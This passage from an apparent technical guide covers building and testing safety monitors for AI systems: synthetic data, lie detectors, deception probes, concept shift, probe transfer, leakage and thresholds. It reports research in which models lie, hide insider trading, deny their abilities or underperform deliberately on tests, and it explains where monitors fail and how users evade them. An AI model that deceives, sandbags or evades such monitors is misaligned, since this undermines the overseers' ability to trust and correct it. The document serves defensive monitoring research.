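The guarantee can fail even when the synthetic data looks very similar to the real data, because two distributions can be extremely close by a standard measure of distance and still have no inputs in common. A classifier that can tell them apart perfectly is a better sign of trouble. Odunlami and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists exactly when the two distributions don't overlap. In practice, a nearly perfect classifier is only suggestive evidence that they don't overlap, because it is based on a limited sample.

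To see how badly a network could fail on real images while doing well on generated ones, researchers used four image generators to recreate 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears. A classifier could tell the generated images from the real ones almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a network on generated images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated images and reached 99.25% on real ones. A developer who tested the network only on generated images would have concluded that it was highly accurate.

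With ordinary training, however, networks that did better on generated images also tended to do better on real ones. Odunlami and colleagues found this in 90 networks of different designs, all trained on generated images alone. For one generator, the error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on real images. The theory doesn't explain why the networks did so well on real images, and the researchers attribute it to the tendencies of neural networks.

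The encouraging result may depend on the fact that the same generators made both the cat and the bear images. The generators' style gave little help in telling the classes apart, so the networks had to learn what the animals look like. In the thought experiment with 5,000 generated harmful examples, the generator's style is the easiest thing to learn. Ordinary training could then produce a monitor that works on synthetic data and fails on real data, without anyone deliberately reversing the labels.

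Some of the guarantee returns if neither the correct labels nor the monitor's scores can change abruptly between similar inputs. The extra error on real data is then at most the share of real inputs that are too far from the synthetic inputs the monitor labels correctly. Closeness is hard to judge for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning. Odunlami and colleagues recommend using much more synthetic data than one would real data, and always validating on real data.

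### Staged lies

A monitor for dishonesty needs examples of AI systems lying. These are hard to find in logs because a false statement might be a mistake, so researchers usually stage them by giving a model a reason or an instruction to lie.

The resulting data can be off-policy, meaning a person or another model wrote the responses, or on-policy, meaning the monitored model wrote them. One set of off-policy lies can be used for many monitored models, but it may contain wording that a particular model would never produce. A probe trained on it also learns from the activations of a model reading someone else's words. On-policy data avoids this mismatch, but the situation can still be artificial because researchers chose the prompts that led to the lies.

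Earlier lie detectors often failed on new kinds of lie, and one suspected cause was off-policy training data. To test this idea, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellowship programme collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 on-policy settings (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, August 2026). In some settings, a model denied having an ability that it had shown elsewhere. In others, it agreed with a user's mistake or gave a false account of how it had reached an answer.

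To identify lies about facts, the researchers asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer. They then asked again under pressure, for instance while the model was acting as a company's spokesperson. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a possible lie and gave it to GPT-5, along with the correct answer and other background information, for a final judgement. Across all the settings, GPT-5 changed about 25% of the original labels.

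They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half of the types of lie and testing on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap.

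The detectors did transfer between similar settings. Training on cases where a model denied being able to make pictures from text characters helped detect cases where a model deliberately played chess badly. Training on lies about facts didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned surface features of each setting, such as agreement with the user, rather than a general idea of lying. On-policy data removed one possible cause of failure but didn't make the detectors general.

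### Probes trained on staged deception

Probes could in principle do better, because a model's activations may contain information about a lie that its text doesn't. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple staged data, such as Llama 3.3 70B's answers when told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic situations, in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence against deception.

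Later tests on other models were less encouraging. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three deception datasets with Gemma 3 models of four sizes. With the largest model, every probe had an AUROC of about 1 on its own dataset, but between 0.147 and 0.774 on the other two. An AUROC of 0.147 means the probe usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

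An independent researcher also tried the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on five smaller models, using three datasets from the original study. The probes' average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 when they were trained and tested on the same dataset, but 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, when they were tested on a different one. The data was off-policy, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had written all the responses. One dataset contained free conversation and another contained multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned something about the format.

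| Monitor | AUROC on the kind of data used in training | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Probes on Gemma 3 27B | about 1 | 0.147–0.774 |
| Probes on five smaller models | 0.88–0.91 | 0.468 on average |
| Probes on Llama 3.3 70B | not reported | 0.96–0.999 |

In one of Kumar's experiments, a probe apparently learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than deception. Kumar told the models to give false answers to factual questions, but in 29% to 41% of these cases the answer was correct anyway. The probe's AUROC was almost the same whether or not the model had lied (1.000 and 0.998 for the largest model). Such a probe might still be useful for detecting a model that intends to deceive, but a deployed AI system may lie without having been told to.

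A probe trained on more varied examples coped better with changes in style, but most of the improvement came with a change of layer. When Kumar asked the largest model to answer in unusual styles, such as slang or sarcasm, the original probe did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.49. A new probe, trained on four styles, reached an average of 0.983 on four others. Kumar attributes the original failure entirely to narrow training data, but the new probe also read a different layer of the model. A probe at that layer reached 0.921 on the same four styles without any training on unusual styles, although the varied data may have helped to choose the layer. Varying the style also didn't test whether the probe had learned to recognise lies or only the instruction to lie.

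### Why one task worked better than the other

Nobody has compared harmful chemistry and lying in the same experiment, so any explanation of the different results is an interpretation. The most plausible one is that Anthropic's written rules define harm by what a text contains, so a language model can write an example to fit a rule, and a reader can check the label from the text alone. Whether a false statement is a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the model believed, which may not be clear from the text.

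If the text doesn't determine the label, training strongly favours a monitor that uses whatever else predicts the label in the training data. For example, in a setting where models often lie by agreeing with the user, agreement is a good clue, but it doesn't help the monitor detect a lie that consists of denying an ability. More examples from the same settings would make the monitor better at using these clues without teaching it to recognise lies.

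Doubtful labels probably made this worse. GPT-5 changed 46% of the labels in one setting, where models judged the same message differently if they thought they had written it. Random labeling mistakes alone can't explain the failure, because they would also have made the detectors worse on the types of lie used in training, where AUROC reached 0.95. More likely, the labels meant slightly different things in different settings. A detector trained on some settings would then have learned a rule that was wrong for others, which is concept shift between datasets.

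Some of the evidence doesn't fit this interpretation. The probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well, even though deception is a hidden state there too. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, could also identify its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked, so those transcripts must have contained enough information for a capable model to detect the lies. The limited ability of the smaller fine-tuned models may have been part of the problem.

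Hopkins and colleagues also used a harder test. They tested their lie detectors on entirely new types of lie, while Anthropic tested its classifiers on new wordings of requests covered by the same rules. The lie detectors did transfer between similar settings. A closer comparison would train a classifier on chemical weapons and test it on biological ones, and that classifier might also do badly.

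It is safest for a developer to define the target by something a reviewer can check in the exchange. Reviewers can label "the agent says the tests passed, but the log shows they failed" more consistently than "the agent is being deceptive". A monitor built on checkable definitions will miss lies that leave no trace in the record, but its developer can write matching harmless examples and check whether the labels are right.

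## Labels and rules that change

An exchange labelled correctly today may need a different label next year. This is concept shift, a change in p(y | x). It can happen when the developer rewrites the rule, labellers start to apply the same rule differently, or words in the exchange come to mean something else.

### Two versions of a rule

Suppose the first version of a usage rule forbids any working code for breaking into a computer system. The second version allows code for standard security tests but adds a ban on helping anyone hide an intrusion. The training set contains 1,000 examples of each of the two requests below, 600 labelled under the first version and 400 under the second.

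| Request | First version | Second version | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that tries common passwords on a login page | Harmful | Harmless | 0.6 |
| How to delete the record of one login | Harmless | Harmful | 0.4 |

If nothing in the text reveals which version a reviewer used, the monitor can only learn the average. For the password script, a score of s gives an average loss of

−0.6 ln s − 0.4 ln(1 − s)

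which is lowest at s = 0.6. The monitor therefore ranks the request that is now harmless above the one that is now harmful, and no threshold can fix that. More data in the same proportions would only make the two scores more precise. If password scripts made up 0.2% of harmless traffic in the running example and the threshold were 0.5, they would add about 2,000 false alarms a day to the existing 1,000.

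The result is less predictable when the two batches differ in more than the rule used to label them. Suppose the older examples are short exchanges from a chat product and the newer ones are long exchanges from a coding agent. The monitor can then learn to apply the old rule to short exchanges and the new rule to long ones, so people who send short messages are still subject to a rule that the developer has withdrawn.

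The old inputs are still useful, so relabeling them is better than discarding them. Relabeling takes much less time if each label is stored with the rule version and clause it was based on. If a change affects 1,000 of 20,000 examples, reviewers who take a minute per example would need about 17 hours instead of 333. Clauses help only with examples that were harmful under the old rule. Harmless examples have no clause attached, so the developer has to search for the ones that a new ban covers.

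The rule also needs fixed versions. The system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) copies its lists of allowed and blocked intents into a snapshot before deployment, so later edits can't alter a rule in use. A new rule first runs in shadow mode on sampled traffic, and the developers examine the cases where its results differ from the active rule's. Those cases would also be a good place to start relabelling.

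### Labellers and teacher models

The same problem can arise under a single rule if one team of labellers accepts a stated research purpose and another doesn't. To find such differences, the developer can have both teams label the same few hundred exchanges. Disagreements caused by different readings of the rule will be concentrated in one kind of exchange, while careless mistakes will be scattered across subjects. In the lie-detector study, for example, GPT-5 changed a much larger share of the labels in some settings than in others.

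Using one language model to label everything removes differences in how teams label, but the model's errors are then systematic. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, drew on 24 public datasets, five of them reserved for testing. A teacher model, Llama Guard 3 8B, labeled about 97,000 training prompts as safe or as one of seven categories of harm, and much smaller models learned to reproduce its labels.

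The teacher often failed to flag personal information, even in a synthetic dataset made entirely of it, so the researchers added the missing category to all 1,711 rows of that dataset. The teacher also marked some prompts safe in two collections that contain only harmful requests. For these prompts, the researchers consulted a smaller version of the teacher and then the original labels. They settled about 150 rows this way and dropped the remaining 90.

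They applied these overrides only when loading the data for training and left the teacher's labels on disk unchanged, so they could train the same small network with and without the overrides. The main measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results. Without the overrides, macro-F1 rose by 0.021 on the main test and fell by 0.013 on a test of adversarial prompts. Both changes are within the noise of a single training run. The overrides touched fewer than 3% of the rows in that training set, so a large effect on the average would have been surprising. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues describe the overrides as a correctness fix that does not measurably reduce performance.

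The teacher never labelled the test data. If it had, a small model that copied the teacher's blind spots would have scored better than one that avoided them. However, the researchers converted the test labels from each dataset's own categories without checking the result against human judgement. All the stronger models, including the teacher, scored poorly on harmful advice and nonviolent crime, with F1 between 0.29 and 0.42. The researchers take this as a sign that the category definitions are at fault, rather than model size.

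### Why unlabelled traffic isn't enough

Suppose a monitor checks a coding agent's commands, and an attacker takes over a popular software package in March. The command to install the package is harmless in February and harmful in April, even though neither its text nor the rule against installing malicious software has changed.

Tests for covariate shift compare the inputs from two periods. When only the labeling rule changes, p(x) is the same in both, so the monitor receives the same commands equally often, gives them the same scores, and flags them at the same rate. The developer therefore can't detect the change from inputs and scores alone, however much traffic they cover.

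Some concept shifts also change the inputs. For example, a new slang word for a drug appears more often as people adopt it. A test on unlabelled traffic can then detect that something has changed, but it can't determine the correct label.

The developer therefore needs fresh labels. To check for a shift in labeling, reviewers can relabel 300 old examples under the current rule without seeing the old labels. If reviewers normally disagree on 5% of cases, about 15 labels should differ without any shift, and 40 would be strong evidence of one. The sample should include every important kind of exchange, because a kind that makes up 0.2% of traffic would appear only about twice in a random sample of 1,000.

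### Replacing the monitored model

A probe can go out of date even if users, rules and labels stay the same. Its inputs are the monitored model's activations, and a new version of the model can produce different activations for the same request. This can change p(y | activations) even when the text of the traffic looks the same.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes on them. The four tasks included detecting harmful requests and personal information. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

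AUROC understates the damage for a monitor that has to keep false alarms low. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median loss across all updates was 0.024 in AUROC but ten percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there, and fine-tuning had mostly moved it to a different direction in the activations. Duan could often repair the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. An operator who wants this option should save the old model's activations on a set of prompts before retiring the model.

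Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes that work on entirely different models. They describe each exchange x by how far it is from several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. For an anchor a, the distance is the angle

arccos( g(x) · g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) )

where g joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list. Two models may have different numbers of activations, but the distance to the 17th anchor has the same meaning in both. A probe trained on these distances can therefore move to a new model once that model has processed the anchors, which need no new labels.

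One task was to predict whether the answer to a maths problem would be right, given the first 128 tokens of the solution. The researchers trained probes on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The anchored probes had an AUROC of 75.3%, compared with 63.0% for standard probes. The monitored model was the same in training and testing, so this shows that anchors helped with new data. When the model changed as well, the anchored probes scored 70.5%.

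Safety labels transferred less evenly. The table gives the AUROC of anchored probes that predict whether a model's reply is unsafe, for prompts from two public datasets.

| Model the probe is applied to | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 94.9 | 87.5 |
| Another model in the original group of six | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 79.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.0 | 72.6 |
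| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.5 | 66.9 |

The BeaverTails results for the last three models are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of their replies were unsafe, which would be between two and ten replies in a test set of 200. Llama Guard 3 8B also supplied all the safety labels, so any systematic errors it makes affect both training and testing. On safety data, anchors gave no advantage when only the dataset changed: they averaged 77.9, compared with 78.3 for standard probes.

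Transfer failed most clearly on MATH, where probes from other models scored about 52 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own activations scored 78.5, so the activations contained a signal that the transferred probes couldn't detect. A monitor's developer would need labelled examples from the new model to discover this failure.

### Users who adapt

Some users change their behaviour because of the monitor. If a service blocks a request, the user learns that the wording failed and can try another. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 65%. Real users learn from each refusal, so their chances may be better. But the ten attempts would also produce about nine flags on one account, so it helps to monitor accounts as well as single exchanges.

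Adaptation changes the data in two ways. New wording for old requests changes p(x | y = 1). If users adopt an ordinary phrase as code for something forbidden, p(y | x) changes too. Suppose 1,000 people a day use the phrase innocently and 20 use it as code. Flagging the phrase would catch all 20 but raise 1,000 false alarms, so the monitor needs other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation or the model's reply.

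A developer who retrains a monitor on recent harmful examples should keep the older examples in the training set. Otherwise the new monitor may miss wording that the previous one caught, and users can go back to that wording.

### Retraining or reading the current rule

When a rule changes, the developer can relabel the affected examples and retrain the monitor (a later section covers the schedule). Alternatively, the developer can use a classifier that takes the written rule as input with every exchange, so that the rule can be edited without retraining.

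OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version judged each text under several policies at once. Its judgments were all correct for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. The internal model that OpenAI uses to read rules is too slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what it checks.

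In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation and a policy of roughly 16 to 33 rules, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The table shows how often a model named exactly the right set.

| | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
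| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The task is easier for a monitor that only has to decide whether to raise an alarm, because a conversation in this test broke about six rules on average and the monitor would need to detect only one. Still, the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is a good reason to keep exceptions out of a rule or to check rules separately. Separate checks are expensive, though, because the policies with exceptions had about 29 rules each, so the service in the running example would need 29 million checks a day.

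A model that is given a rule may also ignore it. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this with conversations that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply user-written policies, gave that verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. Changing the order of the rules also reduced DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. Much of DynaGuard's apparent rule-following may therefore come from a fixed idea of harm learned in training, which editing a rule wouldn't change.

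*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that models respond when a policy becomes more lenient, but rewording the policy without changing its meaning also reverses some verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another. A developer should therefore test a rule reader on the exact policy text it will use, and include pairs in which the same exchange is allowed under one version of the policy and forbidden under the other.

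Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that picks the relevant part of a policy and then classifies the text. The two steps together take 240 milliseconds on average, and the model is 93.7% accurate on the paper's own test cases. *LiSA* (2026) keeps the classifier fixed and builds a separate memory of local rules from users' corrections. Those corrections are sparse and can be wrong, and users who want to evade the monitor would have a reason to submit false ones.

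Rule readers are most useful when rules change often or differ between customers, because nobody can collect thousands of labels for each version. For a stable rule and heavy traffic, a trained classifier is usually cheaper and can be more accurate. The two can also be combined. After a rule change, a slow rule reader can relabel a training set of 20,000 examples once, and a fast classifier trained on the new labels can then score the million exchanges a day. The rule reader then serves as a teacher model with its own systematic errors, so people should check samples of both the labels it changed and the labels it kept.

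## Test sets and alarm thresholds

A developer can judge a training set only by testing the monitor trained on it. The tests have to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms and how much of the harm it catches, and each measurement needs its own test data.

### Two kinds of test data

The false positive rate depends on which harmless exchanges the monitor receives, so the developer should measure it on a random sample of deployment traffic. Reviewers only have to read the exchanges that the monitor flags. The developer can count all the others as harmless, because so few of them are harmful that the rate hardly changes. In the running example, the monitor flags about 1,090 exchanges a day, which would take about 18 hours to review at a minute each.

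Before launch, there is no traffic to sample. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, suggests that the maker of a new cat app ask friends for phone pictures, then replace these with users' pictures after launch. For a monitor, a public collection of chats can substitute for real traffic until launch.

Harm is too rare in random traffic for the developer to measure recall there, so harmful test cases have to come from other sources, such as red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), investigations of real misuse or a language model. Recall can vary widely between categories of harm, so the developer should report it for each category. The probe design that Kramár and colleagues selected caught 91% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, 74% of multi-turn attacks and 58% of attacks rewritten by a language model.

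These figures don't determine recall over all traffic, which is

R = Σ π_c r_c

where r_c is the recall on category c and π_c is that category's share of real harmful traffic. If 80% of the harmful traffic were short requests and 10% each of the other two kinds, R would be 86%. If 30% were short requests, 20% multi-turn and 50% rewritten, it would be 71%. Flagged cases alone don't reveal the true shares. The formula also assumes that the constructed examples are as hard to detect as real ones in the same category, and that no category is missing. A developer who publishes a recall figure for all traffic should state these assumptions next to it.

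### How many examples to test

If a monitor's false positive rate is f, the probability that it raises no false alarms on n independent harmless exchanges is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that the rate is below 0.05%, the developer therefore needs about 6,000 harmless exchanges with no false alarms. If there are any false alarms, the developer needs more exchanges.

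| False alarms in the sample | 95% upper bound on the rate | Exchanges needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | about 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | about 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | about 12,600 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | about 21,000 |

A monitor with an actual false positive rate of 0.03% would produce no false alarms in 6,000 exchanges about 17% of the time, so a larger sample makes sense. In the running example, half of the alarms would be real only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.009%. Demonstrating that rate would take at least 33,000 exchanges, which is a small part of one day's traffic.

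Harmful examples are scarcer than benign ones, so estimates of recall are less certain. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful examples, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 94%. If it catches 900 of 1,000, the interval runs from about 88% to 92%. A developer who splits 1,000 examples evenly across ten categories gets the wider interval for each category.

These calculations assume independent examples, which constructed sets rarely contain. Kramár and colleagues made their jailbreak test set by applying a list of known jailbreaks to the short attacks in the test data. It has 17,108 prompts, but the test data has only 918 short attacks, so there are about 19 versions of each. If a set has m versions of each request, and the results for two versions of the same request have correlation ρ, the n examples are worth about

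n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 requests in 20 versions each and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 examples are worth about 95.

Human red-teaming can give imprecise results even after hundreds of thousands of attempts, because successes are rare. Cunningham and colleagues counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions. They found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on their final system and 13 in 695,000 on an older one, so the final system's rate per attempt was nearly three quarters lower. But if both systems were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the final system would do at least this well about 15% of the time.

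### Weighting a stratified sample back to traffic

A purely random sample contains few exchanges from small groups of users, such as security professionals. The developer can instead divide traffic into strata, test a chosen number of exchanges from each, and weight the results by each stratum's share of traffic. In this invented example, the developer tests far more security questions than a random sample would include:

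| Kind of harmless exchange | Share of traffic | Number tested | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 90% | 6,000 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Coding | 9% | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Security | 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Pooling all 10,000 exchanges gives a false positive rate of 0.29%, which is far too high. The weighted rate is

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.09 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.083%

On the service with a million exchanges a day, that means about 830 false alarms rather than 2,900. If W_h is the share of traffic in stratum h, f_h its false positive rate and n_h the number tested, the variance of the weighted rate is

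Σ W_h² f_h (1 − f_h) / n_h

Kramár and colleagues used a formula of this form for the error bars on their prompted monitor. Here it gives a standard error of 0.027 percentage points, and 90% of the variance comes from ordinary chat. Testing more security questions would therefore barely improve the overall estimate, though it would show more precisely how the monitor treats security professionals.

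The same method can estimate how much harm the monitor misses, but much less reliably. Suppose reviewers read all the exchanges flagged in one day, half of the 10,000 with the next-highest scores, and 5,000 of the rest.

| Stratum | Exchanges | Reviewed | Harmful found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,090 | 1,090 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Next-highest scores | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
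| Everything else | 988,910 | 5,000 | 0 | about 198 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 90/98, or 92%. But finding no harm in 5,000 exchanges from the lowest stratum only shows that less than about 0.06% of that stratum is harmful. That could still be nearly 600 of its 988,910 exchanges, which would make recall as low as 13%. If reviewers had found a single harmful exchange in the sample, it would have counted as 198 and cut the estimate to 30%. Such an audit can reveal a gross failure and supply new test cases, but it can't replace the constructed sets.

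### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test examples influences the monitor or the developer's choices before the test. A common cause is splitting the data at random. If a developer generates 50 versions of each of 100 templates and puts a random fifth of the 5,000 examples in the test set, practically every template will appear in both the training and test sets. The monitor can then score well by recognising the templates. To prevent this, the developer should put related examples in the same set.

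| Keep together | What a random split could reward |
|---|---|
| Exchanges from one user | Recognising that person's wording or repeated attempts |
| Exchanges from one period | Knowing about events and attacks from the test period |
| Examples from one source | Recognising a dataset's format |
| Text from one generator | Recognising a language model's style |
| Versions of one template | Recognising the fixed text around a request |

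The test exchanges should be more recent than the training exchanges, as the exchanges in deployment will be. The developer should also split the data before paraphrasing or translating it, since otherwise versions of the same request can end up in both the training and test sets.

Cunningham and colleagues split their data by person, testing probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. However, when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weight of each by minimising the number of successful attacks on the test data. This leak probably made little difference, because they tuned only one number and equal weights did nearly as well for the best combination.

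Public datasets often overlap because their makers reuse the same prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) removed such overlaps from its test sets. One set of harmful prompts shrank from 2,000 to 1,687, another from 341 to 298, and a third from 362 to 333.

Even after the developer removes every duplicate, the test set may contain only familiar kinds of attack. To measure recall on unfamiliar ones, the developer has to keep whole families of attack out of the training data. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* groups its 24 harmful test sets into families such as ciphers, persuasion, and surface changes like misspellings and translations. The ciphers include Morse code and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. A developer who trains on one and tests on the other learns little about how the monitor would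 handle persuasion. The lie detectors of Hopkins and colleagues did far worse on types of lie that were absent from their training data.

Holding out a family means losing useful training data. One solution is to train several trial monitors, each without one family, and test each on the family it lacks. The developer can then train the final monitor on all the data and use the trial results as a rough guide to how it will handle an unfamiliar family.

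### Whether development data should match the test set

Ng recommends drawing the development and test sets from the same distribution. He imagines a team that develops its cat app on pictures from the US and India and tests it on pictures from China and elsewhere. If the app does well on the development set and badly on the test set, the team may have overfitted the development set, or the test pictures may be harder or just different. If both sets came from the same distribution, overfitting would be the only likely explanation, and the remedy would be more development data.

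Kramár and colleagues deliberately used ordinary prompts unrelated to coding for development and ordinary coding requests for testing, to avoid tuning thresholds on the same distribution as the test. Traffic also changes after launch, so testing on unfamiliar data may give a more realistic estimate of how well a threshold will keep working.

The mismatch also made it harder to choose the best probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest development error. Averaged over ten designs, this reduced the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points from the median version's. Choosing the version with the lowest test error would have reduced it by about 2.1 points, though part of that extra reduction is luck. For one design, the chosen version did slightly worse than the median. The researchers suggest a better mix of development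 data might have led to better choices.

Ng's approach helps developers compare monitors and understand their failures, while the Gemini team's keeps developers from tuning the threshold to suit the test. A developer can get both benefits by using matched development and test sets for most decisions and keeping a separate set of unfamiliar cases for a final check. Ng allows a team to track progress on the test set every week, as long as it never uses the results to make a decision, including whether to return to last week's version.

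Repeated rewriting can also overfit a prompted monitor to its development set. If 20 versions of a prompt all have a true recall of 80%, their measured recalls on 100 harmful examples will differ by chance, and the best will typically score about 87%. With 1,000 examples, the best will typically score about 82%. A developer who reports the best version's development score would therefore overstate its recall. Editing the prompt to fix particular mistakes can increase the overstatement. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their original prompt, some edited in this way, and none had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the original.

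### Separating overfitting from mismatch

To find out whether a monitor's poor results on development data come from overfitting or from a mismatch, Ng sets aside a random slice of the training data and doesn't train on it. The slice has the same distribution as the training set, so overfitting raises the error there too. An increase that appears only on the development set points to a mismatch. Ng illustrates this with a task on which people make almost no mistakes:

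| Error on training data | Error on held-out slice | Error on development set | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | Overfitting |
| 1% | 1.5% | 10% | Mismatch |
| 10% | 11% | 12% | Poor fit to the training data |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | Poor fit and mismatch |

The developer can address overfitting by adding more data of the same kind or using a simpler model. If the problem is a mismatch, Ng recommends finding out how the development examples differ from the training examples and collecting training data more like the development examples.

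A monitor's developer should make this comparison separately for misses and false alarms. If a monitor misses 10% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, its overall error is about 5% on a balanced training set and 0.1% on traffic. The monitor would appear to do better on traffic even though neither rate had changed.

If the slice contains the same templates as the training data, a monitor that has memorised them will do well on the slice, and its failure on development data will look like a mismatch between the two datasets rather than overfitting. Holding out whole templates would reveal the overfitting.

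The development examples may also be harder. To check, the developer can ask reviewers to label them without seeing the existing labels. If the reviewers often disagree, the developer can't expect the monitor to do much better. Ng also suggests adding some development-like data to the training set and seeing whether the error on such data falls.

### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, the developer has to decide how many false alarms a caught case is worth. Kramár and colleagues did this by giving each type of error a weight and choosing the threshold with the lowest weighted average. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, misses had a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives had a weight of 2. The development data contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected only the test scores. With false positive rate f and miss rate m, the threshold minimised

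(50f + 5m) / 55

Here is how this would work for three possible thresholds in the running example, with invented error rates:

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 9% | 25% |
| Weighted error | 1.36% | 1.09% | 2.32% |
| False alarms a day | 10,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Harmful exchanges missed a day | 5 | 9 | 25 |

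The middle threshold has the lowest weighted error. A weight of 50 against 5 seems to treat false alarms as the more serious error, but the weights apply to rates, and there are 9,999 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. The number of false alarms that count as much as one miss is

(5 / 50) × (1 − b) / b

where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 0.01%, this is about 1,000. At 0.1%, it would be about 100. A developer who copies the weights to a service with a different base rate therefore makes a different trade-off.

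Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1 but changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. The table shows test results for the selected design under both weights.

| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
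| Rewritten attacks missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The alternative is to set a limit on false alarms and catch as much harm as possible within it. Ng gives the example of a device that listens for a spoken wake word. Its developers might aim to miss as few wake words as possible while letting the device wake by mistake at most once a day. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic used several limits at once. One let the classifiers add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Kramár and colleagues also tried strict limits but found them confusing, because a tiny change in a false positive rate could rule out a threshold.

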